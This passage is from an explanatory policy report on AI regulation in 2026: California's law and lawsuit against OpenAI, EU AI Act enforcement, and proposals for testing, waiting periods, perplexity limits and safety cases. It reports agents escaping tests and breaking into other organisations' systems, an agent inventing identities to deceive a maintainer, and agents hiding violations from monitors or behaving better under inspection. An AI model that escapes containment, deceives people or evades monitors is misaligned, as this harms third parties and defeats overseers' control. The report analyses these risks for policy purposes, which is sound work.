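The blogger worries that a government with this influence could also press companies to make their models repeat its preferred version of events. He offers no evidence that it did so with GPT-5.6. Still, his worry is a good argument for written criteria, because it's harder for officials to use their power to influence a model's political answers if they may restrict the model only for a specified dangerous ability.

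### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. According to METR's comparison of company policies, it requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This makes a company's published promises legally binding, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state doesn't approve models before release.

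OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with the law in California and the EU |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
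| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

Under the legal framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly by what it calls a "holistic judgment". California could fairly easily prove that the company had skipped a promised test, but it would be much harder to prove that the company had accepted too much risk after running every test. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

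From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relies on two laws that apply to any business, one prohibiting unfair and deceptive practices and the other letting the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

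OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair complaint about who got sued, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

The fines could be small. Bonta cites 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents. If the court counted each as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

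*80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000*

A court that counted every misled customer separately could reach a far larger figure. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The orders he seeks may matter most, because they would force OpenAI to use monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The suit is about what a company does with a model before outsiders have access to it, whereas most other rules in the table deal mainly with models that customers can use.

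OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, and they aren't 80 confirmed attacks. If companies learn from the suit that their own reports will be used as evidence against them, they may look less hard for such incidents. A state can reduce that risk by requiring reports and punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

### The European Union and China

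The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now take increasingly strong steps:

1. Request documents and information, with fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. Test the model itself if the information is insufficient.
3. Order the developer to correct the problem.
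4. Fine the developer or cut off its access to the EU market.

Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the same ceiling for breaches of the act's transparency rules. A company with sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, far more than the $400,000 in the California example. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists loss of the market as the alternative to a fine, and that loss could cost a company even more.

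By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the first of these powers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies about their training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

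Those cases raise the question of when the act begins to apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. On that reading, a developer could keep a dangerous model in testing without answering to the Commission until that happened. The companies may argue in court that the rules don't apply even then, since the act contains exemptions for research.

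Politics may also limit enforcement. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wants the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible for an office that was adding only 38 people.

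A developer can show that it complies with the act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it. Meta has not, but it still has to obey the act and show in another way that it does.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules largely concern what content a service may generate. They also apply to services within China, so they are a weak check on weights that a company publishes for the rest of the world. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published its own safety framework by June 2026. The institute's reviewers called leaving the matter entirely to the government "complete passivity".

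## Proposed rules for releasing dangerous models

Most laws now in force let a government act only after a developer has broken a promise or its model has caused trouble. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules that would apply earlier, in some cases before a company starts training a model. The US Congress has adopted none of them. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, warns that the White House may be unreceptive.

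Two hypothetical cases help to compare the proposals. The first is a closed agent from an American company that does excellent work but opens files without permission in one task out of 1,000. The second is an open model whose weights a foreign developer is about to publish. It is very good at hacking and refuses almost no requests.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | What happens on failure |
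|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | Training, internal use or release of a leading model | A government agency or licensed private testers | The government can block the model |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | A company finishes a much more capable model | An agency that can extend the wait | Nothing further: every such model has to wait, safe or not |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | A model passes a set level of ability | An agency sets the levels | No training or release until safety catches up |
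| Shared limits (OpenAI) | A model is about to pass a level that companies have agreed on | Left open | The company stops until it can show sufficient safeguards |
| Safety cases (OpenAI) | A model is about to enter its next stage | OpenAI | The model stays where it is |

### Mandatory testing

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most capable AI models should go through a process like the certification that authorities require before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers. He had earlier supported only transparency laws, because he feared that rules written too soon would miss the real dangers. He thought the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had now made those dangers clear enough to regulate.

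Under his June plan, every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would need outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-licensed private firms could run the tests. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

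In November Amodei extended the plan to what companies do internally. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using one themselves, and the government could block either step. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI compares this to the way governments supervise banks. thezvi notes that the companies that have already let evaluators in haven't given them quite that much access, partly to protect trade secrets.

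The comparison with aviation has a weakness, because an AI model may behave better when it is being inspected and an aircraft doesn't. Even if the closed agent behaved the same in tests as at work, an inspector who ran 1,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing no violation. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to find one, since they could look through records of how the agent behaved with staff.

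The government might not block the agent even if testers found the fault. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained, would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm from an agent that reads private files would probably be far below those thresholds. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault, but it could probably have sold the model under such a law. A law could deal with lesser faults by letting the regulator order a repair or limit what the agent can access.

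Mandatory testing would work very well for the open model if the government could enforce it on the developer. Testers could remove any refusals the model has, measure how well it hacks, and block its release before anyone had a copy.

### A waiting period and capability thresholds

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. They could still use it for safety research during that time. He compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod, which keeps the reaction from running out of control, as Gupta reports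 in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the idea but estimates that it would gain little time. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the group's model predicts these typical delays:

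| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's own wait of 14 days, if it lasted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are short because a company can keep working with its previous model during the wait. By the same calculation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the longer wait very uncertain. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to judge a pause by its length alone.

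The waiting period would keep the closed agent out of its developer's research for up to three months, but customers could still use it immediately. An insurer could give the agent access to claims files on the day of its release. The rule is mostly irrelevant to the open model, because that model's danger is hacking.

Amodei's capability thresholds would apply to customers too. If a model passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the government could block its training or use. An agency such as CAISSI, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest values for them, so nobody can tell whether either of the two models would cross one.

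Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is much easier to measure than ability or safety. But a METR employee, quoted in the article on perplexity discussed below, thinks that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would not limit. If so, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and would need to measure models' ability to know by how much.

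### OpenAI's shared limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They propose this because people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*).

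Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, since a careful company wouldn't fall behind if its rivals had to stop at the same point. That argument works only if rivals comply, and Diario TI points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role in enforcing the standards.

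### Perplexity as a measure of danger

To know when a model is near a limit, companies need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

*log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

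*perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25% the perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. OpenAI published log-perplexities for its models, and the other figures below follow from the formula if it used natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the right token | What came with it |
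|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Unknown |

The best argument for using perplexity is that important abilities have appeared as it fell, without anyone predicting which would come when. A fall in perplexity might therefore warn of a danger that nobody has written a test for, whereas a test for hacking can detect only hacking. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below a set perplexity until they have, for example, a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

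Perplexity does not reflect anything a company does after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as about equally dangerous. A company that had reached the limit could also keep making its model better at hacking without crossing it. OpenAI therefore wants to use other tests alongside perplexity.

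Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total of 100 on the logarithmic scale. One divides it into 100 tokens and scores 1.00 per token, while the other divides it into 130 and scores 0.77. If the limit were 0.80, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference, but everyone would also have to use the same text. OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders can't see.

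Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. As models approach it, smaller falls in perplexity should bring larger gains in ability, so a limit set slightly too low could allow the release of much more capable models than intended.

Perplexity doesn't measure the closed agent's flaw, because a careful version and a reckless one could come from the same pretrained model and have the same score. OpenAI's condition that monitoring must work would help more, especially if the agent hid what it had done. Anyone with the open model's weights could measure its perplexity and expose a false claim, but by then everyone else could have the weights too.

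### Safety cases as a condition

Rules could also require a developer to make a safety case before its model moves to the next stage. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The case has to show that the system is "safe enough", which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes to mean that it poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

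OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply this idea to reinforcement learning. To continue a training run, OpenAI would want evidence for three claims:

1. The training doesn't reward the model for misbehaving.
2. The model can't get out of its test environment.
3. Live monitoring would notice serious misbehaviour and pause the run before it did harm.

The guidelines also recommend that developers set a level of evaluation awareness at which they block further progress. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doesn't think they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines are therefore closer to good practice than to a binding condition.

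A case for release would need different evidence. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model because it can't yet trust its behaviour. A customer's agent is useful only if it can reach files, e-mail and the web, so a case for release has to depend more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product. It also has to cover malicious users, who hardly matter during training. A case holds only for a given context, so one written for 200 vetted companies wouldn't justify release to the public.

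For the closed agent, part of the case might be a calculation like this one, with invented figures:

*serious harms per task = chance of a violation × share that monitors miss × share of those that do serious harm*

If an agent commits a violation in one of every 1,000 tasks, monitors miss 5% of the violations, and 10% of the missed ones do serious harm, the expected rate is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10, or five serious harms per million tasks. If the agent tends to hide its violations and monitors miss half of them, the rate rises to 50 per million. A reviewer should therefore look hardest at whether the developer measured the miss rate on violations that the agent was trying to hide.

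The developer of an open model couldn't rely on monitoring, account checks or refusals, so it could only argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm or adds little to what people can already do. Neither argument should succeed for a model that is very good at hacking, unless an equally capable model is already public.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it about its own product. thezvi doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy. A safety case is worth much more if the reviewer is independent of the company and can reject the case.

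### Rules against persuasion and deception

None of these proposals is well suited to fraud or influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a dangerous ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A fraud that takes a few thousand dollars from each victim over several weeks fits these conditions badly, although the total loss may be enormous. Rules about how people use agents probably suit these harms better than rules about releasing models.

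The simplest rule would require whoever runs an agent to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU's AI Act already requires this for many uses. Since labels didn't make policy messages less persuasive, the rule's practical value may lie in enforcement. The dating-app studio told its personas never to admit that they were automated. Under a disclosure rule, a prosecutor would need to prove only that the studio gave that instruction, not how much money each user lost because of it.

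Another approach is to give each agent a code that links it to a registered operator, and have e-mail services and social networks check the code. This would have made it easier to connect the French advertising agency's 70 websites. Criminals would leave the code off, however, so platforms would also have to restrict accounts that behave like agents but have no code. Doing this by checking everyone's identity would endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous. Platforms would do less damage if they required a code or an identity check only from accounts that write to hundreds of strangers a day.

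Payment firms can stop a fraud whatever software the fraudster uses, but they need a reason to pay for checks. Suppose a bank's customers lose $10 million a year to fraud, and checks that cost $1 million would prevent $4 million of it. If the bank bears none of the losses, the checks would leave it $1 million worse off. If the law made it refund half of all losses, the checks would save it $2 million in refunds, a net gain of $1 million. However, the bank would also delay more legitimate payments.

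Liability would give AI companies a similar incentive. Amodei wants them to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety rule. thezvi agrees, and both think liability isn't enough without regulation. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model might do $100 billion of damage and its developer is worth $20 billion, the developer stands to lose only a fifth of that amount.

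These rules work fairly well for the closed agent. A customer whose files it opened knows whom to sue, and its developer could attach an identification code that the agent can't remove. That last condition matters because the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. Anyone who ran the open model could remove the code, and a victim might never learn which model had written the messages, though the bank's checks would still work.

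### Capture, delay and favouritism

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, calls testing before release "a DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices where drivers queue. He expects models to wait in line while China pulls ahead, and points out that regulators take years to approve drugs and aircraft (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, since Google alone launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If testers spent a month on each model and handled one at a time, they would need four months to test what one company released in about five weeks.

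A law could reduce the queue by requiring full tests only for models much more capable than earlier ones, and by giving testers a deadline. Lawmakers would then have to decide what happens when testers miss it. Automatic approval would reward companies for overloading the testers, and automatic refusal would prove Sacks right. Letting vetted users have the model while the tests continue seems a sensible compromise.

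Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers, so they will write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei replies that his rules would cover only the leading companies. That would spare small firms, but a newcomer would face the full cost of complying as soon as it caught up with the leaders.

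Anthropic's own conduct gives the critics some support. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Yet a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it proposes in its essays. Lawmakers would do well to give the draft bills more weight than the essays.

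Le Pogam also objects that Amodei wants to control AI but has no plan to control the officials who could switch it off. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei would limit their power to named dangers and wants a defined procedure with protection against political favouritism. There are still grounds for concern. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a licensing system that already exists in practice in the United States. By mid-October the Trump administration hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the supposedly independent centre that Amodei suggests for setting thresholds, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

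Lifland accepts that officials will have to make disputed judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is weak. He still prefers this to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits. His preference seems right if officials must publish their criteria and give written reasons, and companies can quickly appeal to a court. Without those conditions, a regulator could repeat the suspension of Fable 5 whenever it liked.

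### China and developers abroad

Lifland's deeper objection is that rules in one country can't slow AI progress for long enough. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, while Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. By Lifland's figures, the waiting period would delay the most capable systems by 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up more than half of a six-month lead or less than half of a twelve-month one.

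Amodei would protect the lead over China by blocking exports of advanced chips to it and limiting its remote use of foreign data centres. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. The disagreement depends mainly on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei's plan could work with American rules alone if a few extra months are enough, but it needs China's cooperation if the work takes many years.

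Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Neither the closed agent nor the open model is close to superintelligent, so the bill would not prevent the release of either.

The open model is the hardest case for every proposal, because its developer isn't subject to American law. The US government could forbid American websites to host the weights until its testers had examined them. That would slow their spread among ordinary users, but a criminal could download them from a site in another country. Export controls might weaken or delay the developer's next model, but they wouldn't affect the one it is about to publish. Only an agreement with the developer's government could stop that release,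 and that government would have to give up a model its own hospitals and businesses might want to use.
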